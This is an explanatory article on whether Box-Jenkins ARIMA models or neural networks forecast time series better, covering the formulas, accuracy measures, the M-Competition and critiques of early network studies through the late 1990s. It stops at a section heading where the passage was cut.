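# Box-Jenkins models and neural networks in time-series forecasting: which predicts better, from the first comparisons to 2026

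## The two methods and how forecasts are scored

A time series is a set of measurements of one quantity in order of time, usually at equal intervals, such as a shop's monthly sales, a country's quarterly output or the number of passengers on international flights each month. A forecast is an estimate of a value after the last measurement. Time-series forecasting in the narrow sense uses only the past values of the series, so a forecast of next month's sales is based on earlier sales and leaves out prices, advertising and the weather. Firms use such forecasts to plan production, stock levels and budgets.

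Since about 1990, forecasters have disagreed about whether ARIMA models or neural networks predict time series better. ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving-average) models are linear formulas that the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins popularized in a 1970 book. Neural networks are nonlinear formulas with many more coefficients, which a computer adjusts until the formula fits past data. The disagreement is partly about the methods and partly about how their forecasts are tested.

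### ARIMA models and the Box-Jenkins method

According to Makridakis and Hibon's *ARMA Models and the Box–Jenkins Methodology* (1997), Yule introduced autoregression in 1926, Slutsky presented moving-average schemes in 1937, and Wold combined the two in 1938. The methods became practical only in the mid-1960s, when computers became cheap enough to estimate the coefficients.

Write x(t) for the value of the series at time t, measured from its average, and e(t) for the part of that value which the past could not predict. The simplest autoregression is

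x(t) = φ1·x(t−1) + e(t).

If φ1 is 0.8 and this month's value stands 10 units above average, the forecast for next month is 8 above average, and for the month after that 6.4. A moving-average term works on past errors instead of past values. With a term −θ1·e(t−1) and θ1 equal to 0.5, a month that came in 10 units higher than forecast takes 5 units off the next forecast. The general formula has p terms of the one sort and q of the other:

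x(t) = φ1·x(t−1) + … + φp·x(t−p) + e(t) − θ1·e(t−1) − … − θq·e(t−q).

This formula suits only a stationary series, whose mean and variance stay constant and where the correlation between two values depends only on how far apart they are in time. Sales that grow every year are not stationary. Box and Jenkins handle such a series by differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the one before, so 100, 104, 109, 115 becomes 4, 5, 6. The analyst forecasts the changes, then adds them up to return to the original scale. The word "integrated" in the name refers to this summing. For a monthly series with a yearly pattern, the analyst can also subtract the value from twelve months earlier. If the swings grow with the level of the series, the analyst takes logarithms before differencing. An ARIMA(p,d,q) model has p autoregressive terms, d rounds of differencing and q moving-average terms.

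Box and Jenkins set out a cycle of identification, estimation and checking for applying the formula. To identify a model, the analyst transforms and differences the series until it looks stationary, then computes its autocorrelations, which are its correlations with copies of itself shifted by one period, two periods and so on. Partial autocorrelations measure the same correlations after removing the effect of the shorter shifts. The partial autocorrelations fall to about zero after lag p in a pure autoregression, and the ordinary ones do so after lag q in a pure moving-average model. Real series seldom show such clear cutoffs, so the analyst has to use judgement.

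Estimation is more mechanical. A computer searches for the values of φ and θ that minimize the sum of squared one-step errors. The analyst then checks whether the residuals, the errors that remain, correlate with one another. If they do, the model has missed some pattern, and the analyst returns to identification to try other values of p and q.

The weak point, as Makridakis and Hibon observe, is that several models often pass the check, and the procedure gives no sign of which one will forecast best. Box and Jenkins advised taking the one with the fewest coefficients. Automatic ARIMA software makes the choice with a penalised measure of fit. The statisticians Faraway and Chatfield (1998), in *Time series forecasting with neural networks*, give two such measures for a model with k coefficients, n observations and a sum of squared residuals S:

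AIC = n·ln(S/n) + 2k

BIC = n·ln(S/n) + k + k·ln(n).

Forecasters choose the model with the lowest AIC (Akaike information criterion) or BIC (Bayesian information criterion). An extra coefficient can only reduce S, so without a penalty they would always choose the largest model. With 100 observations, the penalty per coefficient is 2 points on the AIC and about 5.6 on the BIC, so the BIC tends to select smaller models.

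Seasonal series need a second set of terms. Allende, Moraga and Salas (2002), in *Artificial Neural Networks in Time Series Forecasting*, write the whole class with the backshift operator B, which moves a series back one period, so that B·x(t) = x(t−1). In this notation the most famous seasonal model, (0,1,1)(0,1,1)12, is

(1 − B)(1 − B¹²)·x(t) = (1 − θB)(1 − ΘB¹²)·e(t).

The first bracket in the name gives the orders from month to month, the second gives the orders from year to year, and 12 is the length of the season. Forecasters call it the airline model, after a series of airline passenger totals that Box and Jenkins analysed. Multiplying out the brackets gives the forecast F(t):

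F(t) = x(t−1) + [x(t−12) − x(t−13)] − θ·e(t−1) − Θ·e(t−12) + θΘ·e(t−13).

The model forecasts each month by taking the previous month's figure, adding the change between the same two months a year earlier, and correcting for recent errors. The coefficient θ sets how much of the last forecast error the model treats as temporary. At θ = 0.4, it ignores 40% of the error and adds the other 60% to the level of later forecasts. Θ does the same for the seasonal pattern, which hardly changes when Θ is near 1 and is almost replaced by the latest year's pattern when Θ is near 0. These two coefficients are enough for the model to follow gradual changes in both the level and the seasonal pattern.

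### Exponential smoothing and naive forecasts

A cheaper family of methods has served throughout as the yardstick. Single exponential smoothing moves each forecast part of the way towards the latest value:

F(t+1) = α·x(t) + (1 − α)·F(t).

With α = 0.3, the latest value has a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21, the next 0.147, and so on. Holt's version adds a smoothed estimate of the trend, and Winters's version adds seasonal factors as well. Alternatively, the forecaster can deseasonalise the data first, dividing each month's value by an index of how high that month usually is. The forecaster then smooths the adjusted data and multiplies the forecasts by the index.

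Single smoothing is itself an ARIMA model. Since e(t) = x(t) − F(t), the smoothing formula is the same as

F(t+1) = x(t) − (1 − α)·e(t),

which is the forecast of an ARIMA(0,1,1) model with θ = 1 − α. An analyst who follows the Box-Jenkins method thus has single smoothing available as one choice among many.

The naive forecast is even simpler: it repeats the last value. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same season one cycle earlier, so the forecast for next March is last March's value. Neither has coefficients to estimate, and a method that cannot beat them has little practical use.

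### Feed-forward networks

The network in most of the early comparisons was a feed-forward network with one hidden layer. Faraway and Chatfield illustrate it with a monthly series and two inputs, the values at lag 1 and lag 12. Each of two hidden units forms a weighted sum of these inputs and a constant, and bends the result with the logistic function L(v) = 1/(1 + exp(−v)). The forecast is a weighted sum of what the units produce:

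z1 = L(a1 + b1·x(t−1) + c1·x(t−12))

z2 = L(a2 + b2·x(t−1) + c2·x(t−12))

F(t) = d0 + d1·z1 + d2·z2.

For any number of inputs and hidden units, with the lags written j1, j2 and so on, the equation is

F(t) = d0 + Σ over units h of dh · L(ah + Σ over inputs i of bhi·x(t − ji)).

The logistic function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An input of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.88 and −2 gives 0.12. The curve is nearly straight around zero and nearly flat far from it. Each hidden unit therefore responds to changes within one range of the data and barely responds outside it, and a sum of several units can fit a curved surface. A rise in last month's sales can then affect the forecast differently after a strong year than after a weak one. An ARIMA model with fixed coefficients cannot reproduce this unless the forecaster first transforms the data. The output stage has no logistic function, because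 it would keep the forecast between 0 and 1.

The coefficients of a network go by the name of weights. Fitting them means minimising the same sum of squared one-step errors as in ARIMA estimation. The computer starts from random weights, computes a forecast for every month in the record, and works out how the squared error would change if each weight moved a little. Backpropagation is the method for that last calculation. It applies the chain rule of calculus from the output back towards the inputs. If r is the error F(t) − x(t), the derivative of r² is

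2r·z1 for the output weight d1, and

2r·d1·z1·(1 − z1)·x(t−1) for the input weight b1.

The second expression reuses the error and the output weight from the previous step, which keeps the amount of computation small even in a large network. In gradient descent, the simplest form of the procedure, the computer shifts every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the total error, recomputes the forecasts and repeats. Faraway and Chatfield used the same derivatives in a faster search routine. They warned that even good routines may need several hundred rounds and may still stop at a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change can improve although a better set exists elsewhere. They advised starting the search from several random points.

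The two-unit network above has nine weights. In general,

number of weights = (inputs + 2) × hidden units + 1,

because each hidden unit has one weight per input, one for the constant and one to the output, and the output has a constant of its own. A network with twelve lags and six hidden units has 14 × 6 + 1 = 85 weights, and ten years of monthly data contain 120 values. The airline model has two coefficients. How much data so many weights require became a long dispute of its own.

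The two families meet when the logistic curve disappears. Without a hidden layer, and with a linear output, the example shrinks to

F(t) = d0 + d1·x(t−1) + d2·x(t−12),

an ordinary autoregression on lags 1 and 12. Patil (1990), in *Neural Networks as Forecasting Experts*, a master's thesis that tested networks against Box-Jenkins models, noted this equivalence and described backpropagation as the natural extension of linear methods to nonlinear problems. A hidden layer of linear units changes nothing, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum: the coefficient on x(t−1) becomes d1·b1 + d2·b2.

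Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, accordingly call ARIMA the linear form of the multi-layer perceptron, another name for the feed-forward network. That holds for the autoregressive part and only loosely for the rest, because the usual network has no moving-average terms. It can imitate them only with a long row of lags. The ARIMA(0,1,1) forecast, written in past values alone, is

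F(t) = (1 − θ)·[x(t−1) + θ·x(t−2) + θ²·x(t−3) + …].

At θ = 0.9 the weights shrink slowly (0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on), so a linear network would need dozens of inputs to copy what the ARIMA model does with one coefficient. Allende and colleagues treat the feed-forward network as a nonlinear autoregression and put nonlinear models that also use past errors in a separate class. A network with a few lags is therefore not an ARIMA model with nonlinearity added, and when it forecasts better or worse than one, the nonlinearity is only one possible reason. The choice of lags, the number of coefficients and the handling of trend and season may matter as much.

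### Testing and scoring a forecast

A one-step forecast estimates the next value from everything known so far. A multi-step forecast estimates values further ahead, and its horizon is the number of periods ahead. To forecast three months ahead, the forecaster can feed the estimate for the first month back into the formula as if it were an observation, then do the same with the estimate for the second. ARIMA forecasts work this way, with future errors set to zero. A neural network can also use this feedback method, or it can have a separate output for each month. Faraway and Chatfield chose feedback because extra outputs require extra weights. With either method, errors tend to grow with the horizon, and forecasting methods may rank differently at eighteen steps than at one.

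A close fit to past data is poor evidence that a model will forecast well, especially if the model has many coefficients, because it can then fit random noise as closely as real patterns. Forecasters therefore choose and fit the model on the earlier part of the series, the training set, and compare its forecasts with the later part, the test set. Only forecasts of data that had no role in choosing or fitting the model count as out-of-sample. An analyst who tries ten networks and reports the one with the lowest test error has used the test set to choose the model, and needs a third set of data to measure its out-of-sample error.

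The comparison then needs a score. The mean squared error gives large misses extra weight but depends on the units, so an average over many series mostly reflects those with the largest numbers. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the outcome, which removes the units but gives enormous values when the outcome is close to zero. Makridakis and colleagues set out two alternatives, both common in later competitions. The symmetric version, sMAPE, divides the error by the average size of forecast and outcome. For k forecasts,

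sMAPE = (100% / k) × the sum of 2·|x − F| / (|x| + |F|).

The mean absolute scaled error, MASE, divides the average error by the average error that a naive forecast made on the past data:

MASE = average of |x − F| over the test set ÷ average of |x(t) − x(t−m)| over the past.

Here m is the length of the season. For monthly data with a yearly pattern, m is 12 and the divisor is the average error of the seasonal naive forecast. For a series without seasons, m is 1.

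For example, the last five values of a short monthly series with no seasonal pattern might be 100, 104, 98, 102 and 108. A forecaster predicts the next three months and then waits for the outcomes.

| Month | Outcome | Forecast | Absolute error | Error as % of average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 106 | 4 | 4 / 108 = 3.70% |
| 2 | 105 | 109 | 4 | 4 / 107 = 3.74% |
| 3 | 120 | 112 | 8 | 8 / 116 = 6.90% |

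The sMAPE is the average of the last column, 4.78%. For the MASE, the month-to-month changes in the known data are 4, 6, 4 and 6, which average 5. The average absolute error of the forecasts is 16 / 3 = 5.33, so the MASE is 5.33 / 5 = 1.07.

A MASE above 1 means that the forecasts missed by more, on average, than the naive method's one-step forecasts did on the past data. Forecasting three months ahead is harder than forecasting one, so the naive method can score above 1 too. In these three months, repeating the last known value, 108, gives errors of 2, 3 and 12, a MASE of 1.13 and an sMAPE of 5.06%, both worse than the forecasts' scores.

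The sMAPE is also asymmetric, despite the "symmetric" in its name. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 150 has an error of 40% and a forecast of 50 has an error of 66.7%, although both miss by 50. A method that tends to forecast low therefore gets a worse score than one that tends to forecast high by the same amount, and the ranking of two methods can depend on which measure is used.

### Box-Jenkins before 1990

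The Box-Jenkins method gained its reputation in the 1970s. Makridakis and Hibon cite a series of studies from 1972 to 1975 in which ARIMA models outperformed large econometric models, which used systems of equations to describe an economy through many variables. *The future of forecasting* (Gardner and Makridakis, 1988) still listed Box and Jenkins's 1970 book among the founding works of quantitative forecasting.

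In 1979 Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon presented a comparison on 111 series to the Royal Statistical Society, in which Box-Jenkins forecasts did no better than those from much simpler methods. According to the statistician Rob Hyndman in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, Chris Chatfield, later Faraway's co-author, found it hard to believe that Box-Jenkins, properly applied, could do worse than so many simple methods. He suspected that the fault lay with the analysts, whom he thought "more at home with simple procedures than with Box-Jenkins".

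Makridakis answered with an open contest, now called the M-Competition, in which experts ran the methods they knew best. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reported the results. The organisers collected 1001 series from firms, industries, national accounts and population statistics: 181 yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly. The shortest had 9 observations and the longest 132, according to Hyndman. Participants forecast the last 6 values of each yearly series, the last 8 of each quarterly series and the last 18 of each monthly series. The contest compared 24 methods, counted as 15 methods and nine variations in *M1 competition*, a page by the organisers' forecasting centre, MOFC.

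Box-Jenkins was the slowest method. Most of the others ran without human intervention, but a Box-Jenkins analyst had to study the graph and autocorrelations of each series, fit a model and check its residuals, which took more than an hour per series on average. The full set would have taken over a thousand hours, so the organisers let the Box-Jenkins analysts and two other participants work on a sample of 111, every ninth series from number 4 onwards.

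Makridakis and colleagues used five measures of accuracy, including each method's average rank across series and horizons. They compared the other methods' average ranks with that of single exponential smoothing on deseasonalised data. The table below shows the differences for Box-Jenkins on the sample of 111 series. A positive number means Box-Jenkins had a better average rank than smoothing, and the last column gives the difference needed for significance at the 1% level.

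| Type of data | Box-Jenkins lead in average rank | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 111 series | −0.09 | 0.36 |
| Yearly | 1.13 | 1.27 |
| Quarterly | 0.39 | 1.02 |
| Monthly | −0.06 | 0.40 |
| Firm-level | −0.19 | 0.57 |
| Macroeconomic | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Seasonal | −0.07 | 0.42 |
| Non-seasonal | 0.36 | 0.46 |

Box-Jenkins and single smoothing performed about equally over all series. Box-Jenkins came closest to a significant lead on yearly data, where trends are strong and single smoothing does poorly because it projects a flat line. But Holt's smoothing, which includes a trend term, beat single smoothing by 2.22 ranks on the same yearly data. The yearly sample had only 20 series, so the test could have missed a moderate advantage for Box-Jenkins, but it doesn't support the belief that an hour of expert modelling produced better forecasts.

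Box-Jenkins did worse on percentage errors than on ranks. Makridakis and Hibon compared MAPE in the 1979 study, the M-Competition and a follow-up contest published in 1993, and found single smoothing more accurate than Box-Jenkins overall and at most horizons. Even a naive forecast on deseasonalised data was more accurate, though by a smaller margin. Everette Gardner, one of the experts quoted in Armstrong and Lusk's (1983) *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*, saw "no important advantage for Box-Jenkins anywhere" in the results. He noted that Emanuel Parzen's ARARMA method was equally robust and ran automatically.

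ARIMA models can forecast worse than single smoothing, even though single smoothing is one of them, because the analyst sees only the past and a wider choice of models brings more ways to pick wrongly. The textbook chapter *ARIMA models* describes the inference that the wider class should do at least as well as its special case, which would follow if the analyst always picked the model that best forecasts the future. In their 1997 paper, Makridakis and Hibon looked for the step that made the ARIMA forecasts worse. An automatic ARIMA program matched the human analysts on the 111 series, which weakens Chatfield's explanation, and it let them test all 1001. Deseasonalising the data first or taking logarithms helped only slightly. Replacing differencing with a trend that flattens out as the horizon lengthens helped consistently in all four versions they tried, because differencing had carried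 recent trends too far into the future.

Defenders of the Box-Jenkins method blamed the data. *Why didn't Box-Jenkins win (again)*, a re-examination of the 111 series, found many that were very short, many with an obvious break in their structure, and many whose past held little information about their future. This is a fair explanation of why careful modelling had little information to use, but it supports the method only for users with longer and steadier records. If the sample resembles ordinary business data, extrapolation from a single series will often fail.

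Box-Jenkins was thus the respected standard at the start of the 1990s, although no one had proved that it was the most accurate method available. The 24 methods compared in 1982 included no neural network, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams did not publish their account of backpropagation until 1986. When researchers then compared networks with Box-Jenkins models, a win over ARIMA alone did not show that the network could also beat exponential smoothing, which needed very little computation.

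## The first comparisons, 1987 to 1993

Physicists made the first striking forecasts with neural networks, using a series unrelated to business. Lapedes and Farber (1987), in *Nonlinear Signal Processing Using Neural Networks*, trained networks by backpropagation at Los Alamos National Laboratory to predict a highly chaotic series. The networks were orders of magnitude more accurate than conventional methods.

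A chaotic series follows an exact rule but looks random. A textbook example, for values between 0 and 1, is

x(t+1) = 4·x(t)·[1 − x(t)].

Starting from 0.300, the rule gives 0.840, 0.538, 0.994, 0.022 and so on. Starting from 0.301, it gives nearly the same values for a few steps, but by the eighth step the first series is at 0.45 and the second at 0.72. A tiny measurement error therefore ruins a long-range forecast, though anyone who knows the rule can still easily compute the next value.

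An ARIMA model cannot represent this rule. Low and high values both lead to a low next value, and middling values lead to a high one, so the best-fitting straight line is flat. Over a long record the autocorrelations are zero at every lag, and the best linear forecast is always the average, 0.5. A network with a few hidden units can fit the curve and forecast the next value almost exactly.

In the late 1980s some people thought neural networks were too imprecise for numerical work and suited only to "fuzzy" qualitative reasoning. *How Neural Nets Work*, by Lapedes and Farber, disputed this. Patil gave business forecasters a further reason for interest, arguing that many economic and industrial series that look random may follow a deterministic rule. If so, a network might find patterns that the Box-Jenkins method had always treated as noise.

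He also saw why the hope might fail. A researcher can generate a simulated series of any length, but a firm has only the months it has recorded, and those may not show the full range of the series' behavior. Real figures also contain random noise, which a flexible formula can fit as if it followed a rule.

### Seventy-five series against Autobox

Ramesh Sharda and Rajendra Patil, at Oklahoma State University, published one of the first tests on a large set of real series in a four-page conference paper in January 1990. They compared neural networks with Autobox, a commercial automatic ARIMA program. They used 75 of the 111 series that the Box-Jenkins analysts had forecast in the M-Competition, after considering which ones the 1983 re-examination had judged unsuitable for Box-Jenkins.

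The network's inputs covered two years of history, which meant 24 values for a monthly series, 8 for a quarterly one and 2 for a yearly one. It had one hidden layer with as many units as inputs. Sharda and Patil held back the last 18 months, 8 quarters or 6 years of each series and forecast one step at a time, giving the network the true earlier values at each step. They concluded that the simple network forecast about as well as Autobox, and they reached the same conclusion in a 1992 journal article.

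In a master's thesis of July 1990, Patil set out to model all 111 series, but some were too short, and the one-step results cover 94. The thesis lists the settings and errors for each series, so readers can check far more than they can in the short papers of the period.

### How Patil built his networks

A label such as 12-12-1 means 12 inputs, 12 hidden units and 1 output. For the monthly series, Patil tried one-year and two-year histories as inputs and forecast up to 18 months ahead, with one output per month. His largest network was 24-24-18.

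During training, the learning rate sets how far each weight moves at every correction, and the momentum sets how much of the previous movement carries over into the next. Patil tried 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for each, nine combinations, and chose 0.1 for both. High momentum risked large errors. On series 409, a 12-12-4 network's error three months ahead was 27% with both settings at 0.1 and 237% with both at 0.9. Training stopped after 1,000 passes through the data, or earlier if the total squared error fell below 0.04. Patil started every network from the same random seed, which made the networks easier to compare, but he did not measure how the starting weights affected the results.

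For the number of hidden units he compared one-month forecasts from four networks with 12 inputs.

| Hidden units | Average MAPE |
|---|---|
| 6 | 14.92% |
| 12 | 12.08% |
| 16 | 19.55% |
| 24 | 21.14% |

Patil chose 12, and from then on used as many hidden units as inputs in every network. But he based this choice on errors measured over the same final 18 months that he used to report his results, so the 12.08% is not an out-of-sample error for the chosen network. Autobox selected its model without using those months.

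The number of outputs also seemed to matter. On series 409, the error one month ahead fell from 31.0% with one output to 8.7% with twelve, and Patil took this as a sign that more outputs improve the forecast. But the 31.0% covers all 18 test months and the 8.7% only the first seven, because he kept training data out of the test by excluding any forecast of a value that had already served as a training target.

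The same rule affects his errors by horizon. Over 38 monthly series, the 24-24-18 network's average MAPE rose gently, from 14.4% at one month to 15.0% at six, 17.4% at twelve and 17.6% at eighteen. Patil described the forecasts as fairly steady, but the one-month figure is based on one forecast per series and the eighteen-month figure on eighteen. He reported no matching ARIMA figures, leaving the comparison with Box-Jenkins at longer horizons for later work.

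In one of his smaller experiments, Patil examined a network trained on series 463, a monthly, seasonal series whose values correlate most strongly with those of the same month a year earlier. The 12-12-1 network's forecasts showed the same correlation, and the input for that month had large weights. Patil concluded that networks can learn rules. The rule in this case is the one behind the seasonal naive forecast, and a seasonal ARIMA model has it built in.

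### The comparison with ARIMA

An appendix to the thesis lists one-step errors for Autobox, for the 1990 network and for a new network that Patil trained with different software. The printed averages are 15.94%, 14.92% and 14.67%. They do not match the rows above them, and the table has 72 series instead of 75. Averaging the rows gives the following results.

| Data | Series | Autobox | 1990 network | New network | New network better than Autobox |
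|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 8 | 24.7% | 13.4% | 2.5% | 8 series |
| Quarterly | 18 | 18.9% | 15.2% | 11.5% | 15 series |
| Monthly | 46 | 16.0% | 16.8% | 14.6% | 27 series |
| All | 72 | 17.7% | 16.0% | 12.5% | 50 series |

The 1990 network beat Autobox on 39 of the 72 series, which is close to an even split and supports the original verdict of a tie. The new network looks much better, but most of its lead comes from the yearly and quarterly series. It won on 27 of the 46 monthly series, a result that chance alone would often produce.

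The yearly errors are hard to believe. Patil rescaled each set of inputs to run from 0 to 1, and his network's logistic output unit also gave a number between 0 and 1. By his description, the scale for a test forecast came from the inputs alone. A network given yearly values of 100 and 110 therefore couldn't forecast more than 110, and on a growing series its forecast should have been too low by at least the year's growth.

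Series 112 does not fit this. A network with four outputs had errors of 0.14%, 1.58%, 3.11% and 4.67% at one to four years ahead. After the first year the error grows by about 1.5 points a year, as it would for a flat forecast of a series that grows 1.5% a year. But such a forecast should also miss by 1.5% in the first year. The errors look as if the first year's actual value was used to scale the data. If so, the network had information about an outcome it was forecasting, and the yearly rows do not measure its skill.

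Some of the Autobox errors, by contrast, look too high. On the monthly series 922, Autobox has an error of 26.4% and the new network 5.2%. Autobox had chosen an ARIMA(2,1,0) model, which starts from the latest value and adjusts it for the last two changes. Such a model should stay fairly close to a series that a network can predict to within about 5%. In Patil's test of longer horizons, a 12-12-18 network's errors on this series rose from 9% at one month to 33% at eighteen, and averaged 27%, close to the Autobox figure. Autobox may therefore have forecast all 18 months from one starting point while the network received each new value as it came, although Patil presents both columns as one-step forecasts. A few series like this would be enough to bias the averages against ARIMA.

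The choice of lags could also reverse a result. Patil wrote that the networks beat Autobox on all the seasonal series with short memory. He took that term from other work and did not say which series it described. On the seasonal series 463, the table gives an error of 6.2% for Autobox and 20.0% for the new network, which had 24 inputs. His 12-12-1 network did slightly better than Autobox, with an error of 5.7%. A forecaster working in real time would have had to choose between one and two years of history before seeing the outcomes.

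The networks usually did badly on the same series as Autobox. On series 715 the errors were 61% for Autobox, 77% for the 1990 network and 84% for the new one. Patil read this pattern as a sign that networks and statistical models work in similar ways. The pattern also fits the complaint that some M-Competition series hold little information about their future. He included neither exponential smoothing nor a naive forecast, so readers cannot tell from the table whether any of the three methods was worth the extra effort.

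### The claim that networks need little data

Patil described neural networks as parsimonious in their data requirements, meaning that they can forecast well from short records. He reached this view from tests in which many networks had far more weights than examples to learn from. A training example, or pattern, is one set of inputs together with the values that followed. A series of n values gives

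n − inputs − outputs + 1 patterns,

and Patil set aside the last 18 of a monthly series for testing. The smallest number of training patterns he allowed was three.

| Network | Weights | Length of series | Training patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-12-1 | 169 | 34 months (series 841) | 4 |
| 24-24-1 | 625 | 66 months (series 661) | 24 |
| 24-24-18 | 1,050 | 62 months (series 724) | 3 |
| 24-24-18 | 1,050 | 126 months (series 922) | 67 |

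A network can produce reasonable forecasts in these conditions. If training starts from small random weights and stops early, the weights may not move far enough to fit every quirk of the data. On a series that changes slowly, almost any forecast within the range of recent values will also have a small percentage error. The 12-12-1 network's 9.5% error on series 841, after training on four patterns, may be due more to how slowly the series changes than to anything the network learned.

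Patil varied the number of network inputs, which did not test the claim. He would have had to shorten the same series step by step and see whether ARIMA lost accuracy faster than the network. Networks with 24 inputs did worse than networks with 12 at horizons up to six months, and better at eight months and beyond. But the larger networks needed longer series, so the two sizes were tested on different sets of series.

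### Longer horizons

Tang, Almeida and Fishwick (1991) compared the two methods again, including at longer horizons, because earlier comparisons had given inconsistent results. Fishwick had contributed to the inconsistency in 1989, when, according to Patil, he found networks inferior in most respects to linear regression and similar methods for fitting geometric data.

The new tests used three series of different complexity, including the airline passenger totals. The network matched or beat the Box-Jenkins model, depending on what Tang and colleagues called the memory of the series. They concluded that networks are robust, need little data and give good long-term forecasts. They attributed some of the ties to the similarity of the two methods, which Patil had also pointed out.

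Any advantage neural networks had at long horizons may have come from flattening trends rather than from capturing nonlinear patterns in the data. ARIMA forecasts tend to extend recent trends too far, as Makridakis and Hibon found, while a feed-forward network flattens them because its logistic units barely respond outside the range of the training data. A smoothing method with a damped trend also flattens trends, using only a handful of coefficients, and comparing the networks with one could have settled whether flattening explained the gain.

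The comparison also used only three series. Tang and colleagues found that the best number of units and the best settings differed from series to series, and they called choosing them an unsolved problem. If they chose by looking at the forecast errors, their results overstate the networks' accuracy, as Patil's do for 12 hidden units. The airline result attracted the most attention, but Faraway and Chatfield later tried to reproduce it and could not.

 

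In a 1991 doctoral thesis at Kent State University, S. Kang compared networks with Autobox on 50 M-Competition series. According to Zhao (2009), in *Neural Networks In Business Time Series Forecasting*, Kang's networks often did better than Autobox when forecasting more than a certain number of periods ahead. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' conclusion about long-term forecasts and is based on many more series. Zhao adds that some researchers disagree.

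### Long memory and short memory

Tang and Fishwick (1993), in *Feedforward Neural Nets as Models for Time Series Forecasting*, extended the comparison to 16 series and concluded that networks outperform Box-Jenkins on series with short memory and give comparable results on series with long memory. The 1991 paper had already stated the same rule based on three series.

Memory here most naturally means how long a value continues to influence later ones. In the simplest autoregression, which has one coefficient, φ1, the autocorrelation at lag k is φ1 to the power k. A monthly series with φ1 = 0.95 has a long memory in this loose sense, because the autocorrelation is still 0.54 after twelve months, while one with φ1 = 0.3 has a short memory, because it falls to 0.03 after three months.

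Statisticians also use a stricter definition, in which a series has long memory only if its autocorrelations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite. By that definition, every stationary ARIMA model has short memory, so the rule would mean that networks forecast better than ARIMA models on exactly the kind of series these models describe. That is implausible as a general claim, because if an ARIMA model with normally distributed errors generated the data, no other method can have a lower expected squared error than that model with the right coefficients.

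The rule is plausible in the loose sense. When memory is short, an ARIMA forecast soon returns to the average. With φ1 = 0.3, for example, if one month is 10 units above average, the forecasts for the next three months are 3, 0.9 and 0.27 units above it. A network can do better if past values contain information that autocorrelations don't capture. The chaotic rule at the start of this section is the extreme case, because it has no linear memory, yet a network can forecast its next value almost exactly.

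The network may instead have won because the ARIMA model was badly chosen. Weak autocorrelations are hard to tell from chance. In 100 observations of pure noise, an autocorrelation can easily reach 0.2 in either direction, so an analyst may choose the wrong ARIMA model for a short-memory series. If that happened, the network's win would not be evidence for or against nonlinearity. A forecast that repeats the average would have been a useful check, since it is hard to beat when past values do little to predict future ones.

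Sixteen series in two groups are too few to separate the effect of memory from that of other differences, such as trend, season and noise. *Comparison of Time Series Forecasting Methods Using Neural Networks and Box-Jenkins Model*, a later test on five series, found a similar pattern, with the two methods tied on seasonal data and the network ahead on irregular data. Patil also stated the rule in his conclusions, although his tables do not sort the series by memory.

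### How a tie became a promise

Patil called networks a promising alternative even though he described his own result as a tie, and Tang and colleagues used almost the same words. Some optimism was reasonable, because researchers had refined the Box-Jenkins method for two decades, and a new method that matched it at the first attempt deserved further work.

A tie gave forecasters little reason to switch methods. Autobox ran on its default settings, while Patil had to choose the lags, the hidden units, the learning rate, the momentum and when to stop training. ARIMA had also done no better in the M-Competition than single exponential smoothing, which took much less work, so a network that only equalled ARIMA might be no better than smoothing either. Hill and co-authors later included smoothing and naive forecasts in their test on the same 111 series.

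Later accounts also overstated the results. Zhao lists Sharda and Patil's 1992 article among the studies in which networks outperformed Autobox on series with short memory or noise, but Sharda and Patil themselves concluded that the network forecast about as well as Autobox.

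## The airline passenger series re-analysed, 1993 to 1998

Chatfield (1993), in *Neural networks*, an editorial in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, asked whether the new method was a forecasting breakthrough or a passing fad. Chatfield, a statistician who had blamed the analysts when Box-Jenkins did badly in 1979, complained that researchers who found networks more accurate had often not followed good practice in fitting the statistical models used for comparison. *Artificial neural network models for forecasting and decision making* (1994), a review in the same journal, reported that some authors wanted networks to replace statistical models, while others feared that enthusiasts had oversold networks.

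Faraway and Chatfield later listed four faults in the computer scientists' studies. Some included no statistical method, some made flawed comparisons, some reported forecasts that may not have been out-of-sample, and some gave too little detail to judge. One of their examples was a 1996 study by Park, Murray and Chen, who compared a network with a Box-Jenkins model of the yearly number of sunspots. The model was a second-order autoregression from the 1970 edition of Box and Jenkins's book. By 1994 the book included a warning that this model almost certainly did not fit the series adequately. Chatfield also suspected that researchers were more likely to publish results that favoured a new method than results against it.

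The two statisticians then tried neural networks themselves. They wrote their programs around free functions for S-PLUS, a statistical language, rather than use commercial packages, because they wanted to work as an applied statistician would on a first attempt.

### The series and the Box-Jenkins forecast

The airline series gives the monthly number of international airline passengers from January 1949 to December 1960. Its 144 values range from 104,000 to 622,000. The totals rise over the years, and the gap between summer and winter widens roughly in proportion. A Box-Jenkins analyst usually takes logarithms and then fits the two-coefficient airline model.

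Faraway and Chatfield hoped that a network could model the widening swings directly, so that the analyst would not have to choose a transformation. Chatfield had found that choice awkward when he analysed a sales series with Prothero in 1973. Faraway and Chatfield also wanted to see whether they could repeat the good results that Tang and colleagues had reported on the airline series in 1991.

They fitted each model to the first 132 months and forecast the last 12, the whole of 1960, in two ways. They made all the multi-step forecasts from December 1959. For the one-step forecasts, they gave the model each true value as it became available, without refitting it. The score is the sum of the twelve squared errors, on data in thousands of passengers divided by 100. One unit is therefore 100,000 passengers, and a sum of 0.39 corresponds to a typical error of √(0.39/12) = 0.18, or 18,000 passengers.

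The airline model scored 0.39 on multi-step forecasts and 0.43 on one-step forecasts. Without logarithms, its multi-step score was 34% worse. The version of Holt-Winters smoothing that multiplies by seasonal factors needs no logarithms. It was about as accurate as Box-Jenkins, so a neural network had to beat both methods to replace them on this series.

### Scaling and local minima

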